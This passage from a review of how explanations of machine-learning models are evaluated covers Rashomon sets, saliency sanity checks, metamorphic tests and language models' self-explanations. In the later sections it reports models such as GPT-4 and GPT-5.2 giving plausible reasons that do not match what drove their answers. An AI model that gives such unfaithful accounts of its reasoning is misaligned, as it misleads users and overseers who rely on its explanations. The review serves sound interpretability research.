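Conditions also change. If the bank started lending in a country where women and men have similar incomes, the two features would become independent, and models A and B would disagree about half of the applicants. Nobody could have predicted this from their equal scores on the old data. The follow-up itself notes that models in a Rashomon set can diverge on other kinds of input. For a similar reason, Hase and Bansal included altered film reviews that no real critic would write. A model will respond to such inputs somehow, and they wanted to assess all of its behaviour.

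An applicant who acts on an explanation can also break a correlation. If a model uses income and the explanation names savings, which usually rise with income, saving more will not change the decision. Chen and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found that Shapley values that ignore correlations were more effective for changing a model's prediction. With Shapley values that respect correlations, they identified more of the truly relevant features when the model used only a few. AXE gives credit to correlated features, so it is better suited to finding patterns in the data than to advising an applicant.

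Proxies for protected attributes are the hardest case. The follow-up states that AXE "can determine when protected attributes are used to make predictions". The ten models support this only where no other feature predicts the output nearly as well. Someone concerned only with outcomes may not mind, because without the mixed cases Models A and B refuse exactly the same people. An explanation of Model A that named sex would even draw attention to the effect on women. But if the law forbids the bank to use sex as an input, only Model A complies, and the bank cannot use AXE to find out which model that is.

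## Can explanations be tested by whether they tell models apart?

AXE cannot distinguish two models that make the same predictions on the dataset. A more direct test is to run one explainer on two models that work differently and check whether its explanations differ too. The tester doesn't need the correct explanation of either model, but has to know that they work differently.

### Scrambling the weights

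In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested explainers that produce saliency maps, which are heat maps of how much each pixel matters to an image network. They computed the map for a trained network, then replaced the weights in its last layer with random numbers. They randomized the next layer down as well, and so on to the first, comparing the new map with the original at each step. Once every layer is randomized, nothing the network learned is left, so an explainer that still returns the same map can't be describing what it learned.

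In a second test, they trained a new network on the training images with shuffled labels. It memorised the false labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. An explainer should produce different maps for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps barely changed as the researchers scrambled all 17 blocks of Inception v3, a large image network. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines sharp changes in a picture without using any model.

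An edge detector is a real example of an explainer that never runs the model. It might do well in the pointing game, because the sharpest edges in a photograph often belong to the main object. But it fails the randomisation test, because its output for a given image is the same for every network.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. After they scrambled several blocks of the model, the shape of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the rank correlation with the original stayed well above zero if they ignored signs. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. A linear model *w*·*x* shows why. Its gradient is *w*, which scrambling turns into noise. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, so the scrambled model's map is noise multiplied by the picture.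 Its signs are random, but it is still zero wherever the picture is black.

### Objections to the randomisation test

A good explainer can fail the test because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that pictures of handwritten digits are blank except for the digit. An untrained network may therefore respond mainly to the digit, and a trained network should too, so similar maps may be right for both.

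They therefore designed tasks in which only part of the picture matters. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both were 99% accurate. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of the two determine the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object, and their maps clearly differed from those for an untrained network. The evidence is mostly example pictures, but they are enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but doubt that it helps anyone choose an explanation method, since both methods pass when the task is suitable.

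Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give another reason why a good explainer may score badly. Scrambling the upper layers changes less than one might expect. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the picture, nothing above them can respond to it either. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. By the paper's formula, if one group of signals is ten times as strong as another of the same size, the weaker group will contribute more under random weights at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers scrambled one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 image classes remained correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

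A useless explainer can score very well on the randomisation test. One that returns fresh noise every time gets close to the best possible result, because two maps of pure noise have nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which raises their scores. Binder and colleagues also ran a sensitivity metric that blurs the most important regions of each picture, and on it Guided Backpropagation clearly beat gradients, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, not to rank the explainers that pass.

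Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing. Gradient explainers then scored worse, but the widest gap between explainers shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second repair avoids comparing maps. It scrambles the whole network and measures how much the entropy *ξ* of the explanation rises:

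score = (*ξ*(after) − *ξ*(before)) / *ξ*(before).

Entropy is high when the importance values are spread evenly over their range and low when most of them are similar. Guided Backpropagation ranked above gradients by this score, the reverse of the original finding.

Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the three versions on a scale where 1 is perfect. One of the repaired versions beat the original in each of 16 settings, though often by less than the variation between runs, and no version scored above 0.74. The entropy score can also miss changes in an explanation, because entropy depends on which values occur and not on where they occur. If scrambling moved all the importance from a bird's beak to the sky and left the values the same, the score would be zero, as if the explanation hadn't changed.

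All ten explainers in the study, including Guided Backpropagation, responded to scrambling to some extent and so passed the yes-or-no version of the test. Some researchers still infer more from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after scrambling and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but noise would have produced the same low similarity.

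The randomisation test does not address the bank's problem, because a scrambled network is not accurate and so is not in the Rashomon set. An explainer could pass the test and still give the bank the same explanation for Models A and B. For example, it could return the lending expert's reference explanation whenever a model's predictions are mostly right, and noise otherwise.

### Two networks with a known difference

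Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared networks that all worked. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 pictures for each combination, or 100,000 in total. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked what each network needed for its task.

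| Test pictures | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, 10% is chance. Nobody knows exactly how important each pixel is to either network, but the object clearly matters more to the object network. The model contrast score measures whether an explainer picks this up:

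model contrast score = *G*(object network) − *G*(scene network),

where *G* is the average importance of the pixels inside the object, on a scale from 0 to 1, over pictures that the network classifies correctly. An edge detector would score 0, because its two maps are identical. Grad-CAM had the highest score of the explainers that work on pixels. Only TCAV, which measures how strongly a whole concept such as "dog" influences a class, did better.

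These two networks perform different tasks, so they don't belong to one Rashomon set. Yang and Kim came closer to comparing networks from one set in a second experiment, where they trained ten networks to name scenes. In the first network's training images, dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, so a dog was a perfect clue to the scene. For each further network they added dogs to one more kind of scene, until a dog was no clue at all for the tenth. All ten recognised 92% to 98% of bamboo forests with a dog in them. Without the dog, the first six networks recognised only 75% to 81%, while the other four recognised 93%.

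Accuracy on ordinary pictures therefore didn't show how much each network relied on the dog. The researchers measured that reliance with pictures of bamboo forests without dogs, which none of the networks had seen in training, but they could then score the explanations on ordinary pictures. The importance that TCAV and Grad-CAM gave the dog closely followed the drop in accuracy. The other explainers' results changed much less from one network to the next, and Guided Backpropagation always showed the dog's outline. In Yona and Greenfeld's pictures, Guided Backpropagation does tell two networks apart, so its ability to do this seems to depend on the task.

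A larger contrast gets a better score, although nobody knows how large the contrast should be. An explainer that exaggerated every difference would therefore score best, which makes comparing the series of scores with the drop in accuracy a better check. A high contrast score also doesn't imply success on other tests. Plain gradients had a low contrast score, yet they were among the two best explainers at giving a pasted object less importance than the piece of scene it covered.

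### Five relations between explanations and behaviour

Yang and Kim had to build their models so that the difference was known. Spieker and colleagues wanted a test for existing models, so they borrowed metamorphic testing from software engineering. Testers use this method when they don't know a program's correct output, but do know relations that its outputs should satisfy. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check that the program returns the same value for 1.2 and π − 1.2.

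The researchers defined five such relations between a model's explanations and its response when one feature changes by a fixed amount. They tested the relations on the 16 house-price models described earlier and on a second Rashomon set, chosen in the same way from 85 models that predict wine quality. Both sets were chosen from six types of model, but the house-price models that qualified were all boosting models, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. The 27 models in the wine set were 16 forests of larger trees and 11 boosting models. The table gives the share of tests in which each relation failed.

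| Relation | What should hold | SHAP, housing | LIME, housing | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The top feature moves the output more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Shared feature | Models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Divergence | Models with different top features are each more sensitive to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
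| Irrelevance | Features with importance near zero have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Proportion | The top two features move the output in proportion to their importance | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The divergence relation applies only when two models' explanations have different top features. With SHAP this happened in 10% of comparisons for housing and 12% for wine. With LIME it happened in 3% for housing and practically never for wine, where all 27 models had the same top feature on the test cases.

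When top features differed, the models mostly showed no matching difference in sensitivity. The failure rates of 66% to 76% are close to chance. If the named features had nothing to do with sensitivity, and the two models' sensitivities were unrelated, each model would be more sensitive to its own feature half the time. Both models would be more sensitive to their own features a quarter of the time, so the relation would fail in 75% of cases.

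The paper's definition of this relation can conflict with the score used to measure it. Under the definition, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. Under the score, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than to the other model's. Suppose the first model's output moves by 5 when its own top feature changes and by 4 when the second model's top feature changes, while the second model's output moves by 2 and 3 for the same changes. The score counts this as a success because 5 exceeds 4 and 3 exceeds 2. The definition counts it as a failure because the second model's top feature moves the first model's output by 4 and the second model's by only 3.

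### Erased differences and spurious ones

LIME's uniform results could mean that it missed real differences between the models, or that one feature dominated all of them. Spieker and colleagues leave this open and warn practitioners not to assume from such results that the models work alike. The other results somewhat favour a dominant feature. The differences SHAP showed between the same models had little support in the models' behaviour, and LIME's full rankings matched the measured sensitivities slightly better than SHAP's did, with average rank correlations of 0.71 against 0.63 for housing and 0.31 against 0.29 for wine. LIME was also among the five explainers with which Müller and colleagues found large differences between equally accurate neural networks, so the method itself is probably not the cause of the uniformity.

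Simpler cases clearly show, without any reference explanation, that an explainer can erase differences between models. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations gave Models A and B nearly the same explanation, although they use different features. A score can even reward an explainer for erasing differences. When Spieker and colleagues counted all pairs of models, including those with the same top feature, LIME got a perfect divergence score of 1.00 on the wine data, because a relation about differing explanations can't fail if the explanations never differ.

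Conversely, the high failure rates for divergence suggest that differing explanations need not mean differing models. Two linear models with weights (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50) have different top features but behave almost identically. Sampling noise in an explainer can also swap the ranking of two features of similar importance. An auditor who treated every such swap as a difference in mechanism would often be wrong.

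SHAP may deserve a milder verdict, however, because its values don't measure the response to a fixed change. All the models in both sets also consist of decision trees, whose output changes in steps, so a fixed change to a feature may not alter the output even if the model uses that feature heavily. Spieker and colleagues chose the size of the change from preliminary trials and concede that it may create unrealistic inputs. They used 50 test cases per dataset. They regard a failed relation as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the explainer is at fault.

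The bank could find a misleading explanation without comparing models. Suppose an explainer attributed the decisions of both Model A and Model B to income. The divergence relation would never apply, but the faithfulness relation would fail for Model B, because changing the recorded sex would change B's decisions and changing the income would not. Like any sensitivity metric, this test relies on applications with unusual combinations of income and sex.

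### Looking for what good models share

Differences between models are sometimes a nuisance. A biologist who wants to know which genes affect a disease doesn't care how one particular network works. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that researchers who each analyse a single model can reach different conclusions from the same data. The remedy is to look at many good models and report what they have in common.

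Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, add that even the full Rashomon set is not enough, because it depends on which cases happen to be in the data. They took an artificial dataset of 124 cases and made 500 new versions by drawing cases from it at random, with repeats. The Rashomon set contained ten models for some versions and over ten thousand for others. Model class reliance for one feature ran from −0.1 to 0.33 in one version and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where 0 means that the model doesn't need the feature. Researchers working from these two versions would therefore disagree about whether a good model can ignore the feature.

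Their method averages over both sources of variation. For each resampled dataset it finds the Rashomon set and measures how important feature *j* is to every model in it. The Rashomon Importance Distribution is then

RIDⱼ(*k*) = average over resampled datasets of the share of good models for which feature *j* has importance *k* or less.

A feature whose distribution lies well above zero is important to most good models on most versions of the data. Applied to human immune cells, the method pointed to a gene, LINC00486, that nobody had studied in connection with HIV.

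To draw conclusions about the world from models, we have to assume that models which match the real process in their errors also match it in the importance of features. Donnelly and colleagues show that this assumption is realistic for several types of model, including linear ones. But it can fail, as it does with models A and B. Without the 20 mixed cases, both models are always right, so we can't tell from their errors which feature the real process uses.

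Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, object to averaging. They generated data from the formula

*y* = −8 cos(*x*₁ − *x*₂) cos(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + 1.5*x*₃,

plus a little noise and a fourth feature that has no effect. The formula treats *x*₁ and *x*₂ alike. They trained five neural networks, all with small errors, and explained a prediction for a case in which every feature had the same value. The average SHAP values were 4.65 for *x*₂ and 3.90 for *x*₁, which wrongly suggests that *x*₂ matters more. Four of the networks ranked *x*₂ first. The fifth ranked *x*₁ first, and it had the second-lowest error of the five.

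Their alternative is to keep only the statements on which every good model agrees. All five networks rank *x*₁ and *x*₂ above *x*₃, and *x*₃ above *x*₄, so the explanation keeps those statements. The networks disagree about the order of *x*₁ and *x*₂, so the explanation leaves the two unranked. Mathematicians call such an incomplete ranking a partial order. Laberge and colleagues prove that every statement in it also holds in the rankings that averaging would give, so the method only removes doubtful claims from those rankings. The method can work with the whole Rashomon set for some types of model, including additive models and random forests.

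More data can also make good models more alike. Poiret and colleagues trained models of many types on five datasets and found that their SHAP explanations gradually converged as the number of cases grew. With fewer than 128 cases, the explanations varied too much to support conclusions. But more data of the same kind would never settle the choice between A and B, because each is right on half of the mixed cases.

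For the bank, consensus is the wrong aim. No ranking of income and sex holds for both models, so a partial order would leave the pair unranked. Averaging is worse, because it gives a figure that describes neither model. Shuffling the recorded sex raises Model B's error by 49 percentage points and Model A's by none, so the average is 24.5 points. A regulator who applied that figure to Model A would wrongly accuse the bank of using sex, and one who applied it to Model B would underestimate that model's reliance on sex by half.

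The bank can still learn from the spread across the Rashomon set. Model class reliance shows that an equally accurate model that ignores sex exists. To make sure it adopts that model, the bank then needs a faithful explanation of a single model.

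## Does the same problem arise when language models explain themselves?

If Models A and B were language models (networks trained to produce text), the bank could ask each one why it had refused an application. Both might reply that the applicant's income was too low. This would be true of Model A but false of Model B, which decides by sex. A scorer who compared the replies with the lending expert's reason would still give both full marks. Language models are especially likely to score well this way because their training text contains many human reasons for decisions, so they can give the expected reason whether or not it affected their decision.

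### Human reasons as the reference

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added written explanations to a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. According to *NILE* (2020), annotators first highlighted words that could explain the correct label, then wrote an explanation using those words. Because they explained the label rather than a model's output, the reference explanation is the same for every model.

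People word their reasons so differently that automatic scoring is unreliable. Researchers therefore usually compare a random sample of 50 to 100 written reasons with the model's by hand, as *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports.

Highlighted words are easier to score. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets, on subjects from film reviews to clinical trials, in which people marked the evidence for the right answer. A highlighted passage counts as a match if its intersection over union with a marked passage is above 0.5. People agreed fairly well on what to mark. On the six datasets where the researchers measured this, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

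DeYoung and colleagues state that a good match shows that an explanation is plausible, but doesn't establish that the model relied on the highlighted words. Their benchmark therefore also includes two sensitivity metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The reference also depends on the annotators' instructions. In e-SNLI, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence if the first neither implied nor contradicted it. A model that reached this answer by comparing the two sentences would score lower for faithfully highlighting words in both.

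GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, gave a good reason for an answer that misdescribed its own behavior. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. The dataset's answer is also yes, and an annotator might well have written the same reason. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 answered no. It may have reached the first answer in some other way, or it may have used the reason for the first question but not the second. In either case, the reason would have matched the reference but misled anyone who used it to predict GPT-4's next answer.

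In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) blame ordinary training for such failures because nothing in it ties the text of an explanation to the computation that produced the answer.

### Predicting the answers to altered questions

Chen and colleagues turned the pork belly question into a general test, called counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model will answer related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader should infer that it will also say yes for penguins. Some related questions have nothing to do with the explanation, and the scorer leaves these out. If *C*\* is the set of questions that remain, then

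precision = (questions in *C*\* that the model answers as the reader inferred) / |*C*\*|.

This method scores an explanation against the model's own behaviour. The explanation "All birds can fly" is false, but it gets a perfect score if the model's answer is that penguins can fly. A second score, generality, is higher when the questions in *C*\* are more varied.

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on questions with two possible answers. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more precise. As a check, the researchers made models explain the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

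A figure of 80% is hard to interpret by itself. A capable model answers most simple questions correctly, so a reader who ignored the explanation and gave the correct answers would often be right about the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much the explanation adds. They ask other language models to predict the answers with and without it, and calculate the normalized simulatability gain:

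NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation has removed a third of the errors and the NSG is 33%.

They turned rows from seven datasets, including the Pima diabetes data, into short descriptions of a patient, an employee or a moral dilemma. The altered question was another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which mostly avoids the problem of off-manifold inputs. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped on average, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The average NSG was 43% for diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas.

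Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle is respectable and might match many people's own reasons, but it does not explain why the answer changed with the victims' sex. Misleading explanations do not seem to hide social bias in general. In the dataset on income, changing sex, race or age did not make them more common, while changing education did.

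Results with human readers are weaker. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered general-knowledge questions.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The improvement was about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance, while confidence rose a lot. Language models acting as judges gained far more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. But the judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. A high score with language models as predictors is therefore poor evidence that an explanation will help a person.

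Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for behaviour whose cause nobody had planted. Their system finds an odd response, edits the prompt and measures how often the response recurs. For instance, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts when its parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to write explanations of such behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

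They also gave a predictor three tools that read the target model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. None of the tools helped the predictor judge which edits would matter any better than it could by reading the conversation alone. A description based on a model's activations can therefore add nothing to what a capable predictor would guess without them.

### Controls with a second model

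A generic explanation may still produce a real gain in prediction. Suppose every capable model relies heavily on glucose when diagnosing diabetes. The sentence "glucose was high" would then help predict any of them, and a model could write it without using any information about itself. Without a control, an explainer that gave the same sensible reasons for all capable models would pass the test.

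Mayne and colleagues checked for this by replacing each explanation with one from a different-family model that had given the same answer. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the original gain remained after the replacement.

| Family of the model predicted | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
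| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanation was better in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning information about a model that is available to the model but not to an outside observer. However, about nine tenths of the gain did not depend on whether the model wrote the explanation itself. Some of the rest may come from reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, although the Gemma models, which don't do this, also had a small advantage.

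Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made the control stricter by giving both models the same evidence. They trained one model on up to 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its response to a given prompt would be. They trained a second model on the same questions and answers about the first. Then they tested how well each model predicted the first model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt. If the first model had learned about itself only from the training examples, the second should have predicted its behaviour equally well.

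| Model whose behaviour was the target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although it had seen no questions about the new behaviour.

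The same paper reports several failures. Before the special training, models predicted themselves about as well as always guessing the most common answer would, so the result does not support the self-descriptions of untrained models. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points. The trained models could not predict features of long responses, such as the main character of a story they would write. Llama was right 74.5% of the time about whether a hint or a challenge from the user would change its own answer, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Llama therefore showed no advantage on the task closest to what someone wants from an explanation.

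*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model does because the two had different training data or learn in different ways. Testing in both directions does not remove this objection, because each model might find patterns like its own easier to learn.

The test also concerns outputs only, so like AXE it cannot separate Models A and B without the mixed cases.

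### References taken from inside the model

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained explainers to predict the results of experiments on a target model. In one task, they replaced some of the target's internal activations with those from a different prompt, and the explainer had to predict the new output. In another, the explainer had to predict whether and how the target's answer would change without a hint such as "Hint: B". The table gives the share of exactly correct descriptions when the target was Qwen3-8B.

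| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

A third task was to describe in words which inputs activate a given internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B. A judge compared the descriptions with reference labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when describing its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. But two models closely related to Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1. The advantage over Qwen3-8B seems to come from having similar internal activations, not from being the same model. An explainer may easily outscore a distantly related model, but that does not show it could tell closely related models apart.

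All three tasks score explanations against a ground truth that changes with the target model, but that ground truth can still be faulty. When Li and colleagues tested how well each description predicted the feature's activity, the trained explainer scored 45.1 and the reference labels scored 43.3. Scoring by agreement with those labels would have counted some of the explainer's improvements as errors.

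Other evidence on privileged access is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edited prompts, each on data about itself and on data about the other. The model trained on the other's data did as well as the one trained on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models judged the setting that controls their output's randomness no better than they judged other models' settings. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour, though performance did not carry over easily between tasks.

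Sometimes even a simple classifier can do better than a language model at predicting facts about the model's own activations. Earlier studies had sorted prompts by a model's internal activations and found that the model could learn to predict the groups from examples. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tried the same task with simple classifiers that saw only the input. In one case, the groups reflected whether a model's own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt had more influence. The classifier saw just two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome", as the network represents them before any processing. It was right 57% and 50% of the time on two versions of the task, compared with 48% and 42% for Gemma 3 27B. Success at this task is therefore not evidence that a model has used its internal state to answer.

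### Agents that reproduce published explanations

Researchers also use language models to explain other networks, and they often check the results against published human work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that studies circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task inside a language model. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. The agent designs experiments on each component, describes its role and groups components with similar roles. GPT-5 then matches the descriptions to those in the original human study of the circuit.

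The agent looked competitive with the human experts across six published analyses. But it did no better than a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass.

One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude could list the heads in the well-known circuit for this task, and their roles, from memory without running any experiments. The published explanation describes a particular network, GPT-2 Small, so it is not an input-only reference. But a system that has memorized it could score well without examining the network, much as an edge detector can score well in the pointing game.

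To see whether the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. The match with the published roles fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so memory alone can't explain the agent's success. The match changed little when less was shuffled, which could mean either that the agent was using its memory or that it could still read the results.

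The published explanations were also sometimes doubtful. One study had labelled a head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this label. In a check on 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the head more accurately would have received a lower score because its description differed from the published one.

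Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a score that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swap the weights that control where a head looks, then separately the weights that control what it copies, and average the two changes in output to get a distance between the heads. A grouping gets a high score, up to 1, if heads are closer to heads in their own group than to heads in other groups. For the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 Small, the human experts' grouping scored 0.21, the agent's 0.03 on average and random groupings −0.28.

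On that task, groupings with higher swap scores tended to agree more with the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.74. For the same task in Pythia-160M the correlation was only 0.03, so the swap score and agreement with the experts can rank explanations quite differently. The swap score depends on the particular network, and remembering a paper is no substitute for testing it, but the score tests only the grouping. An agent that grouped the heads correctly but described every group wrongly would score the same as one that also described them correctly.
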